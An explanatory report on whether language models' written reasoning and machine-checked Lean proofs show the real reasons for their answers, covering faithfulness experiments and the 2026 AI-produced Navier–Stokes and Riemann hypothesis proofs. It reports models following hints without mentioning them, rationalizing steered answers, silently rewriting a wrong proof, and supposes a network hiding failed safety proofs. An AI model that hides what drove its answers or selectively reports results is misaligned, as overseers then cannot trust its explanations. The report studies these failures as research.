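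Training a network only on whether its answers are right can make it less likely to give the real reason for them. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic from questions with hints that were correct 75 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to follow the hints, including wrong ones, but it seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training made it mention them much more often. A reward for valid proofs has the same weakness as a reward for right answers, because the network earns it whatever led to the answer.

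### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity just before the reasoning starts. They scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5.

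The score was above 0.9 on questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports for all but one combination of model and task. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of the largest Gemma model from 65 to 90 per cent. The models seem to have worked out more of the answer in their written reasoning when they could not easily answer without it.

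While the model was writing, the researchers then pushed its internal activity in the direction the probe had found. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. When the push produced a wrong answer, the reasoning tended to fail in one of two ways. In confabulation, the model invented a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and reasoned correctly from it. In non-entailment, the premises were true but the answer did not follow from them. Another study, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), gives the example of a chain of thought that pointed to option B but ended with option D.

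Cox and colleagues also changed the reasoning itself. When they replaced it with dots, at most 20 per cent of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the models mostly did not need their reasoning. But when they replaced it with misleading reasoning, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed for every model. Both tests were needed to show that a network that already has an answer can keep it when its reasoning is removed and still change it when given reasoning that contradicts it.

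Studies of reasoning models provide similar evidence. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering that activity reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often rationalized the reversal.

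Studies of arithmetic, by contrast, suggest that models use their written steps to reach the answer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports that a probe could read the final answer only 17.9 per cent of the time before the model began writing the steps, but 95 to 100 per cent of the time while it was writing them. Weaker tests would have suggested that the model had an intermediate result early, partly because they picked up a digit copied from the question. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave reasoning written by one version of a model to other versions. On ten problems that the receiving models could answer correctly without it, the supplied reasoning was wrong and led them to the wrong answer every time.

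Written reasoning therefore causes some of a model's answers but not others. It is more likely to cause the answer when the question takes several steps that the model cannot do without writing them out.

### Editing a structured justification

A chain of thought has no exact meaning, so it is often unclear what answer an edited version should lead to. Somov and colleagues avoided this by using justifications from which a program can calculate the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a list as true or false and then giving a total grade. If each item is worth two points and the model has marked three as true, the grade should be 6. If the researchers change one of those three to false and ask for the grade again, it should be 4.

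The other tasks were fact-checking with a list of sub-questions, checking a statement against a table with a query, and predicting the output of a short Python program with a step-by-step trace. The results for the largest of the 12 models, Qwen3-235B, show how much the task matters:

| Task | Answer matched the model's own justification | Answer also matched after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry | 83% | 70% |
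| Fact-checking | 45% | 10% |
| Checking against a table | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting program output | 74% | 16% |

Without any editing, the model's traces agreed with its predictions three quarters of the time. But the model could also read the program, and it usually followed the program when the trace conflicted with it. That is sensible if the edited trace contains an error, but it also shows that the model did not depend on the trace.

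Telling models to treat the edited justification as authoritative had mixed results. With the strongest instruction, the share of cases in which Qwen-3 8B's answer matched the justification both before and after the edit rose from 52 to 63 per cent on grading but fell from 31 to 21 per cent on fact-checking. Training the model on examples of following the edits raised the grading figure to 73 per cent. On fact-checking, the same training raised accuracy from 63 to 92 per cent but did not make the model more responsive to edits, which suggests that answers can improve without justifications becoming more faithful.

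### What carries over to formal proofs

Somov's study comes closest to testing whether a formal proof gives the real reason for a network's answer. No one appears to have published an experiment that involved editing a kernel-checked proof to see whether the network changed its answer.

Such an experiment would be easy to set up for claims about the everyday world. A researcher could take the proof that Pingu flies, replace the premise that all birds fly with the premise that no penguins fly, and ask the network again. It is harder in mathematics because consistent axioms can't prove both an answer and its opposite, so a researcher can't edit a valid proof to support the opposite answer and keep it valid. A researcher could still delete the proof, break a step, or substitute a different proof of the same answer. They could also plant hints to see whether these still influence a network that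 has to supply proofs.

However, hint studies could not be scored in the usual way, by checking whether the explanation mentions the hint. A professor's preference for option C does nothing to establish the statement being proved, so it has no place in a formal proof. Even a network that always disclosed what influenced its answers would leave the hint out of its proof.

The distinction between confabulation and non-entailment also applies to machine-checked proofs. A kernel rejects non-entailment, which used to be common. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an analysis of 455 olympiad problems in which only 12.5 per cent of o1's correct final answers came with fully correct reasoning. But a kernel accepts confabulation, because the conclusion does follow from the invented premise. In pure mathematics, checking the statement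 and its axioms can exclude invented premises too. A model then can't produce a post hoc proof of a wrong answer, but it can still produce one for a right answer as easily as before.

The design of some systems shows whether the answer or the proof came first. In the pipeline Lin and colleagues describe, a language model proposes candidate answers before the prover starts, so the proof can be the reason the system chose one candidate over the others but not the reason the model proposed it. A justification can therefore be faithful for one decision and post hoc for another, and a user should know which decision it explains.

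Even when a prover works alone, its proof may not show why the network believed the claim. *MathAdv* (2026) found that some successful Lean proofs are short because the library already contains a closely matching theorem, which the proofs cite.

### Keeping the route of a written proof

If a network's written reasoning did cause its answer, a formal proof that follows the same reasoning could also be faithful. Mao and colleagues built Pistis, a system to produce formal proofs that follow written reasoning. They call this property "faithfulness", but this report calls it fidelity, because they compare the formal proof with a text and not with what caused an answer.

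One example is Euclid's proof that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side, AB, is longer than the other, AC, and cuts off a piece of AB equal to AC. This makes a smaller triangle that would have to equal the whole one, which is impossible. A much shorter Lean proof shows that the triangle is congruent to its mirror image. Lean's kernel accepts this proof, although it uses none of Euclid's steps.

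Pistis requires five things of a formal proof besides validity:

- **Coverage:** the pieces into which the system divides the text add up to the whole text.
- **Atomicity:** each piece makes one assertion.
- **Atomic faithfulness:** the translation of each assertion and assumption is accurate.
- **Order:** the formal steps come in the same order as the sentences.
- **Citation:** a theorem that a sentence cites appears before the step it supports.

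A program checks coverage, order and citation, and human experts check the other two. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then fill in the details between the steps.

The researchers applied this to 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. Fourteen reviewers compared a sample from Book I with LeanEuclid, an earlier formalization, without knowing which was which. They gave Pistis an average of 4.52 for how well the steps matched the text, against 3.68 for LeanEuclid. When comparing how well the proofs represented the textbook, they preferred Pistis 73 per cent of the time. The researchers also found 52 gaps in the proofs, including two wrong citations in the English edition. In one case, Euclid bisects a line, but the edition cites the proposition about bisecting an angle.

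The method can also expose a bad step in AI-written reasoning. An AI-generated proof about isosceles triangles claimed that an angle was a right angle. Pistis kept the claim as a separate step and proved it false, whereas an ordinary prover could have reached the true conclusion by a different route. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests whether translators are also faithful to the original proof by deleting the justification for a step and checking whether the Lean version keeps the gap or fills it.

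Mao and colleagues point out that no formal proof can follow its source completely, because it has to include what the author left out. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) calls the assumptions that someone adds to make an argument formal "guards". The proof includes these guards even though the network may never have used them in its reasoning. The five conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and the evidence so far covers only Euclid's geometry. Most importantly, if the source text is a post hoc justification of the answer, a formal proof that follows it exactly is one too.

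### Computing the answer from the proof

A more direct remedy is to have a separate program, rather than the network, compute the final answer. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate a question into a mixture of plain language and code, and a separate program ran the code to get the answer. *Logic-LM* and LINC do the same with logical formulas.

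Suppose Ana has £50 and tickets cost £8 each. The model writes a program that divides 50 by 8 and rounds down, and the computer outputs 6. If someone changes the price to £10, the output becomes 5. Because the computer gets the answer by running the code, no experiment is needed to show that this last step meets the causal definition.

But the program does not explain why the model wrote it that way. If the question also mentioned a booking fee of £3, the right answer would be 5, and the code would not show why the model left out the fee. The model could even have guessed 6 and then written a one-line program that outputs 6. That program would pass the same test, since changing the line changes the answer. A University of Pennsylvania summary of *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists making the translation stage interpretable as the remaining challenge. Young adds that the approach does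 not extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into symbols.

Somov and colleagues also tried this remedy, having the models pass their justifications to a tool that calculated the answer. In most cases, this reduced the gap between agreement before the edit and agreement both before and after it to less than three percentage points. They conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of the calculation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because on the Python programs the more capable Qwen models had been among the least faithful to edited traces, which the researchers attribute to the models bypassing the trace.

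Relying on an outside calculation can also make answers worse. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave models corrupted tool results for questions they could answer correctly on their own. Models that got 85 to 94 per cent right without the tool adopted the corrupted result on 49 to 60 per cent of those questions. In these cases the tool result caused the answer, and the answer was wrong. When a system computes its answer from a proof, a bad premise will likewise override a correct answer the network would have given on its own.

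### Proofs about the network itself

The proofs discussed so far are about numbers, triangles or birds, but a proof can also be about the network itself, with its parameters as the premises. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of very small networks this way.

Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The researchers trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent, and worked out how they find the largest number. A network gives each number a weight, called attention, that is on average about 3.4 times the weight it would give a number one smaller. It then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For 5, 9, 8 and 2, about 77 per cent of the attention would go to 9 and 22 per cent to 8, so the network would output 9.

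Running a network on all 16.8 million possible sequences would prove how accurate it is. The explanation makes shorter proofs possible. For example, the researchers proved that such a network is right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler ones, which have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, so far fewer sequences need checking. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume that the resulting errors do as much harm as possible.

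| Proof | Calculations, roughly | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |

All three proofs are valid, but the one that tries every sequence treats the network as a black box and doesn't show how it works. A short proof with a high guarantee indicates understanding. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher when the approximation was closer to what the network does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks.

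A compact proof of a network's accuracy comes much closer to the real reason for an answer than a proof about the numbers does. The proof that 9 is the largest of 5, 9, 8 and 2 holds whatever the network does, while a compact proof would fail for a network that worked differently enough. But the compact proof is about accuracy over all sequences, and it does not give the reason for any particular answer.

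The method was also hard to extend. The networks had only one layer and lacked some standard components of language models, but when the researchers simplified several parts at once, the worst-case errors still multiplied until the guarantee was useless, although the actual errors were small. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. They suggest that arguments about typical errors might avoid this problem, but these would lack the certainty of a proof.

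### When a valid proof is enough

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can reasonably ignore whether the proof gives the real reason for the answer. The kernel checks a proof the same way whatever the author's motives, and under proof irrelevance, Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Mathematicians often guess a result long before they prove it, and this does not count against the proof. Rejecting post hoc proofs would also be wasteful, because guessing an answer and then proving it is often the easiest way to get a proved answer. Young reports that Baker and colleagues make a similar argument about written reasoning, which they say can be very useful for monitoring a model even when it does not exactly match the model's computation.

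This view is right about the proved statement, but people also use proofs to decide how far to trust the network on other questions. Suppose a network copies a hint on each of 100 problems, 75 of the hints are correct, and a prover finds valid proofs for all 75 correct answers. The next problems come without hints and are too hard for the prover, so the user can judge the network's answers only by its record. The 75 proofs suggest that the network is good at mathematics, but it has not solved any of the problems. Only an experiment that removed or changed the hints would have revealed this.

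A valid proof can also hide a selective choice of premises. If every premise is certainly true, leaving out another fact does no harm, because adding true premises never makes a valid proof invalid. If the premises are uncertain, the omission can seriously mislead the reader. Suppose a system has stored the fact that Pingu is a penguin but tells the reader only that Pingu is a bird. The kernel will still accept a proof that Pingu flies, and since most birds fly, the reader will be fairly sure of something false.

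A proof may also rely on a premise it never justifies. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports an audit of eight informal proofs by an AI model, all of which failed because of this "premise smuggling". A formal proof has to state such a premise, but that helps only if someone reads it and knows enough to object.

The choice of what to prove can mislead in the same way. A network that checks a program might report proofs of 46 safety properties and leave out the four it could not prove. A client can prevent this by fixing the list of properties beforehand and requiring a result for each. In open-ended work, where the network makes the list, a causal test is more useful. A researcher could keep the evidence the same, change who would benefit from the conclusion, and see whether the network picks different premises or theorems. If it does, the beneficiary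 influenced the choice, and that influence would not appear in any of the proofs.

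## AI-written proofs in mathematics: the 2026 cases

Most of the theorems in the experiments described so far already had a published proof. In late 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of two results that nobody had proved before. OpenAI announced in September that its agents had shown that the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's model Claude.

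Neither case was an experiment. A reported success does not show how many other problems the same system failed to solve, and nobody repeated the work without the AI or without the people who guided it. The two cases show that AI-written proofs are possible and what happens when people check them, but not how often an AI system would solve an open problem or how much of the success was due to the AI. A fixed list of open problems, with every attempt reported, would be better evidence on both points.

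### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, which is one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. If a flow stops being smooth, it is said to "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time.

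Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to 8 September. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about related work with Alpöge, which built on a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic, and Bubeck called the allegation "false and inflammatory". The two announcements came within hours of each other, so the problem may have been close to being solved anyway, which makes it harder to say what OpenAI's agents contributed.

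According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, OpenAI ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel, at a reported cost of $15 million. OpenAI published a paper with a collection of Lean files.

The result concerns a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force, chosen by whoever writes the proof. The official description of the prize problem accepts a blow-up of this kind as a solution, but the theorem does not show whether a fluid with no outside force can blow up. A formal statement can therefore match the official problem and still leave a reader's question unanswered. OpenAI also announced a blow-up without any outside force, but for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

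### Where the paper and the Lean code differ

OpenAI describes its repository as containing Lean formalizations of the results in the two papers. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code and finds that the paper and the code sometimes prove different things.

Their main example is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the size of the solution *φ* of the equation N*φ* = *F* and of its derivatives. Here *F* is a known smooth function on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), and N takes the derivative in one fixed direction. To bound *m* derivatives of *φ*, the paper requires bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but the closest Lean theorem requires bounds on *m* + 5.

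The extra derivative comes from a small difference between the proofs. Both write *F* as a sum of waves, each with a frequency *k*:

1. If *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, the wave with frequency *k* has a size of at most about 1/|*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. Taking *m* derivatives of *φ* multiplies this by up to |*k*|ᵐ, and undoing N multiplies it by up to about |*k*| more. That leaves 1/|*k*|³.
3. The number of frequencies of size about *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so all the waves together add up to roughly the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³, or 1/*r*². This sum is finite, so the bound holds.

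The Lean code assumes one more derivative, gets 1/|*k*|⁴ in the second step, and also ends with a finite sum. Its theorem is weaker than the lemma because it assumes more about *F*, so the kernel's check of that theorem does not verify the paper's bound. The paper's bound is still easy to confirm by hand, because the three steps above are essentially the paper's proof. Since *F* is smooth, all its derivatives are bounded, which is probably why the Lean proof could use one more.

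The other example has a larger mismatch. To show that two solutions of the equations must be the same, the paper bounds a term involving the difference between their pressures. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between their velocities within a large region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses only a special case and compensates with another inequality. A likely reason is that the special case is much easier to prove from scratch. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment, as in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the two bounds are hard to compare.

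### What the mismatch leaves unverified

If the kernel accepts the Lean proof and the final statement is right, the main theorem holds even if a lemma in the paper does not match its Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues accept this. They argue that the Lean code gives no assurance that OpenAI's printed proof is right, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

They show how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The model instead wrote a proof that used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and it compiled. FaithformBench measured this kind of silent correction in single steps, but here the model replaced a whole argument. Someone who saw only that the Lean file compiled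 might think the wrong proof had passed.

The same could happen with a lemma in a long paper. A mathematician who needs the bound in Lemma 8.6 for another problem would probably cite the printed version, which the kernel never checked. A formal belief system avoids this if it stores only the Lean theorems and treats the prose as commentary.

The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence. Bastounis and colleagues present each mismatch alongside a reading by GPT-6 Astra, and their prompts told the model that they were "concerned" about a mistranslation before asking it to find one. A chatbot may agree with a worry the user has already expressed. But the two examples do not depend on the chatbot, because the article prints the relevant Lean code, including the number 5, from a fixed version of the repository. The researchers also say they checked both proofs by hand.

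Their broader claims have less support. They write that OpenAI's code "often" has stronger conditions than the paper, and they name two more Lean theorems that need the extra derivative. For further mismatches, they refer readers to another experiment with an AI model. Based on preliminary checks, they think the Euler proof very likely contains substantial mistranslations. They looked for mismatches rather than sampling lemmas at random, so their examples can't be used to estimate an error rate. It is also unclear how much OpenAI had promised. A repository that formalizes "the results" of a paper could reasonably prove the paper's main theorems using different lemmas.

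The article also argues that no program can translate every statement faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which a certain equation has no solution, and then states a trivial fact about 1/(*n* + 1). If the equation has a solution for every number, there is no such *n*, and the statement has no clear meaning. No program can decide in every case whether such an *n* exists. A careless translation would compile even if it doesn't, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty.

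That is correct, but it has little bearing on ordinary papers, since few texts contain definitions like this one. Human translators also face the same limit. A translator can avoid the problem by adding "if such a number exists" as a premise, which leaves the doubt visible to the reader.

Errors in formal statements do more harm than errors in their proofs. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Meta claimed in spring 2026 to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users objected, and one of them, Jack McCarthy, reported that he could not find a single accurately formalized statement in one of the books, although Meta had claimed that 56 per cent were accurate. These comments come from an online discussion, not a systematic audit. If they are right, Lean's kernel accepted valid proofs of statements that did not match the textbooks'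 theorems.

### Whether the Riemann theorem says the right thing

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, along with about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. There was no conventional paper. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, many news reports repeated his remark, which he later called a joke, that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages.

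Nobody could check the proof by reading it, but the statement takes up only two lines in Mathlib. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Lean supplies an arbitrary one, and excluding 1 keeps that value from affecting the statement.

This definition predates the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a formal statement of the hypothesis as part of a project that also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. So neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording, and nobody could have tailored it to this proof. The surrounding theory also helps guard against an error in the definition, because if Mathlib's zeta function were defined wrongly, some of the known theorems about it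 would probably have turned out to be unprovable, as happened with the wrong definitions in the textbook experiment.

A dishonest author could still prove a different theorem under the same name, or alter Mathlib's definition of the zeta function in the submitted files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports checks against both. All 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. A separate file stated the theorem using only Mathlib, and a program confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two independent tools, one of them Comparator, found the same match.

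The library proves four further theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis to a wider family of functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions. In their statement, the communities vouch only for the original hypothesis. For the other theorems, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to an explanation of why the Lean versions correctly express the theorems.

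The evidence for fidelity is therefore much stronger here than in any of the translation experiments. Experts wrote a short statement in advance, others examined it, and programs compared it with the theorem, a level of scrutiny that few claims will receive.

### Whether the proof is valid

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published results within hours of the announcement. Every file compiled without errors. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the 17 million lines hide no `sorry` or added premise that the proof relies on. He also exported the proof as a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes. An exported file contains no program to run, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the checkers that read it. By late evening on 20 November, Universal Time, the kernels had given these verdicts:

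| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Each file separately | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean's official kernel | The exported proof | Still running |
| nanoda | The exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version | The exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Lean4Lean | Each file separately | Accepted all 175,187 |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | The exported proof | Declined to check it |

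Lean4Lean at first did not finish checking five files because they exceeded its limit on computing steps, and it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one kind of data type it uses, not because they found a mistake. The newest con-leche supports that type.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported file. The communities' statement lists the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers as having checked the export. A day later, ENTER.CO reported that two of the official kernel runs on Sutherland's page were still going, so the statement presumably relies on someone else's run. This matters little, since the same kernel had already accepted every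 file separately.

Con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound, an assumption Lean cannot avoid. This answers the worry from the Collatz affair that an AI system might find a false proof that exploits bugs in several kernels at once, because a kernel with a correct soundness proof has no such bug. People still have to trust the program that checked the soundness proof, the compiler and the computer, but an error there would matter only if it let this particular proof through.

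Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check from Alpöge's original archive and also found no errors. Both he and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming assistant made by Anthropic, whose model had helped to write the proof. Both mathematicians published their logs, and anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the proof and run a kernel on it. If readers had to rely on Claude Code's results instead, Anthropic's part in both the proof and its verification would be a serious conflict of interest.

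For the same reason, it matters little that Alpöge works for Anthropic, or that the company went public that week. The chance that the Riemann hypothesis is false is now tiny, and probably smaller than the chance of a serious error in a typical long paper checked by a few referees.

### What mathematicians have learned

They have learned that the hypothesis is true, which is useful in itself because large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, assume the generalized version. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers, for instance, is fast, but mathematicians could prove that it always gives the right answer only by assuming the generalized hypothesis. In Lean, such a theorem has the hypothesis as a premise, and anyone can now supply the proof and remove the premise without understanding the proof. This works only for results that need the hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions.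 Some theorems assume it for wider families, which Alpöge expects to cover later but has not yet covered.

Much less is known about why the hypothesis is true. The broad idea comes from Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. His method uses something like differentiation, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge instead uses a long chain of transformations, and he credits Claude with working out how long the chain has to be.

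He does not claim to understand all of it. Mint (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". In a footnote reported by Hindustan Times, he says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He describes the Lean code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard, and expects others to simplify the argument a great deal.

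Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of the thirteen outright, but the Lean library contains a complete proof, so the gaps are only in the guide's explanation. Rubinstein's page also lists a shortened Lean proof, dated 25 November.

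The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been certified but not yet explained, whereas Hales could explain his argument for the Kepler conjecture before anyone could certify all of it.

### Whether a proof that nobody understands is enough

Mathematicians mostly agree on the facts but disagree about how much they matter. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, said that the computer is "way pickier than I am", so a proof it accepts will very probably satisfy him. But he normally finishes reading a proof with a deep understanding of why the result is true, which he lacks here.

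James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told reporters he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Eugenia Cheng goes further and does not consider the proof mathematics at all, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be an achievement in helicopter technology but have nothing to do with mountaineering.

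The objection is also practical, because mathematicians had hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would bring techniques they could use on other problems. A theorem that they can only cite gives them its consequences but not its methods. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, from June 2026, counts understanding, clarity and judgement as products of mathematics, alongside results. A September declaration initiated by 25 Fields medallists warns that mass-producing "true/false" statements could damage mathematics.

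Whether the proof becomes a first step toward understanding or a substitute for it depends partly on whether people extract its ideas within a few years. Alpöge has said that he intends to "write it properly". But AI systems can now produce verified proofs much faster than people can study them. Bastounis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem also ran to 13 million lines. People already understood a proof of that theorem. If most new theorems are instead proved before anyone understands the proof, mathematicians will have to choose which proofs are worth the effort of understanding, since a kernel only checks whether a proof is correct.

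The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, and its president, Martin Bridson, has said that they date from "a pre-AI era". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expected the way from there to rigorous human understanding to be arduous. It said that the rules rest on two principles, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". A kernel check can satisfy at most the first of these. On Navier–Stokes, the update said only that the institute was following how understanding of the claimed solution developed.

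### Understanding the proof and knowing the model's reasons

People who complain that nobody understands the Riemann proof mean that nobody can follow why the theorem is true. Whether the proof reflects what led Claude to its conclusions is a separate question. A proof can be easy to understand and still be post hoc, as the factorization of 91 was in the earlier example.

Understanding why the Riemann hypothesis holds may not help explain how Claude worked, or vice versa. A clear textbook proof would show mathematicians why it holds, but would probably leave out the detours and lucky guesses that led Claude and Alpöge to their proof. People might therefore learn even less about Claude from it than from the 17 million lines. A complete record of Claude's work could be accurate but far too long for anyone to learn from.

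The proof is almost certainly not why Claude would call the hypothesis as a whole true. Most mathematicians believed the hypothesis long before November, and every large language model is trained on their writings. A model without access to the proof would very likely call it true too.

Neither case provides evidence about what caused the individual steps. OpenAI's paper and its Lean code bound the same pressure term in different ways, so at most one of them can record how the agents first reached that step. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge writes that Claude suggested a chain of √*X* transformations to handle a sum over the numbers up to *X*. The kernels verified the finished argument, but this doesn't show what prompted the suggestion. Claude may have derived the chain's length from the structure of the problem, or tried several lengths until one worked. Anthropic could investigate by returning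 the model to the point just before the suggestion, removing or changing parts of what it had read and written, and checking whether it still proposed √*X*.
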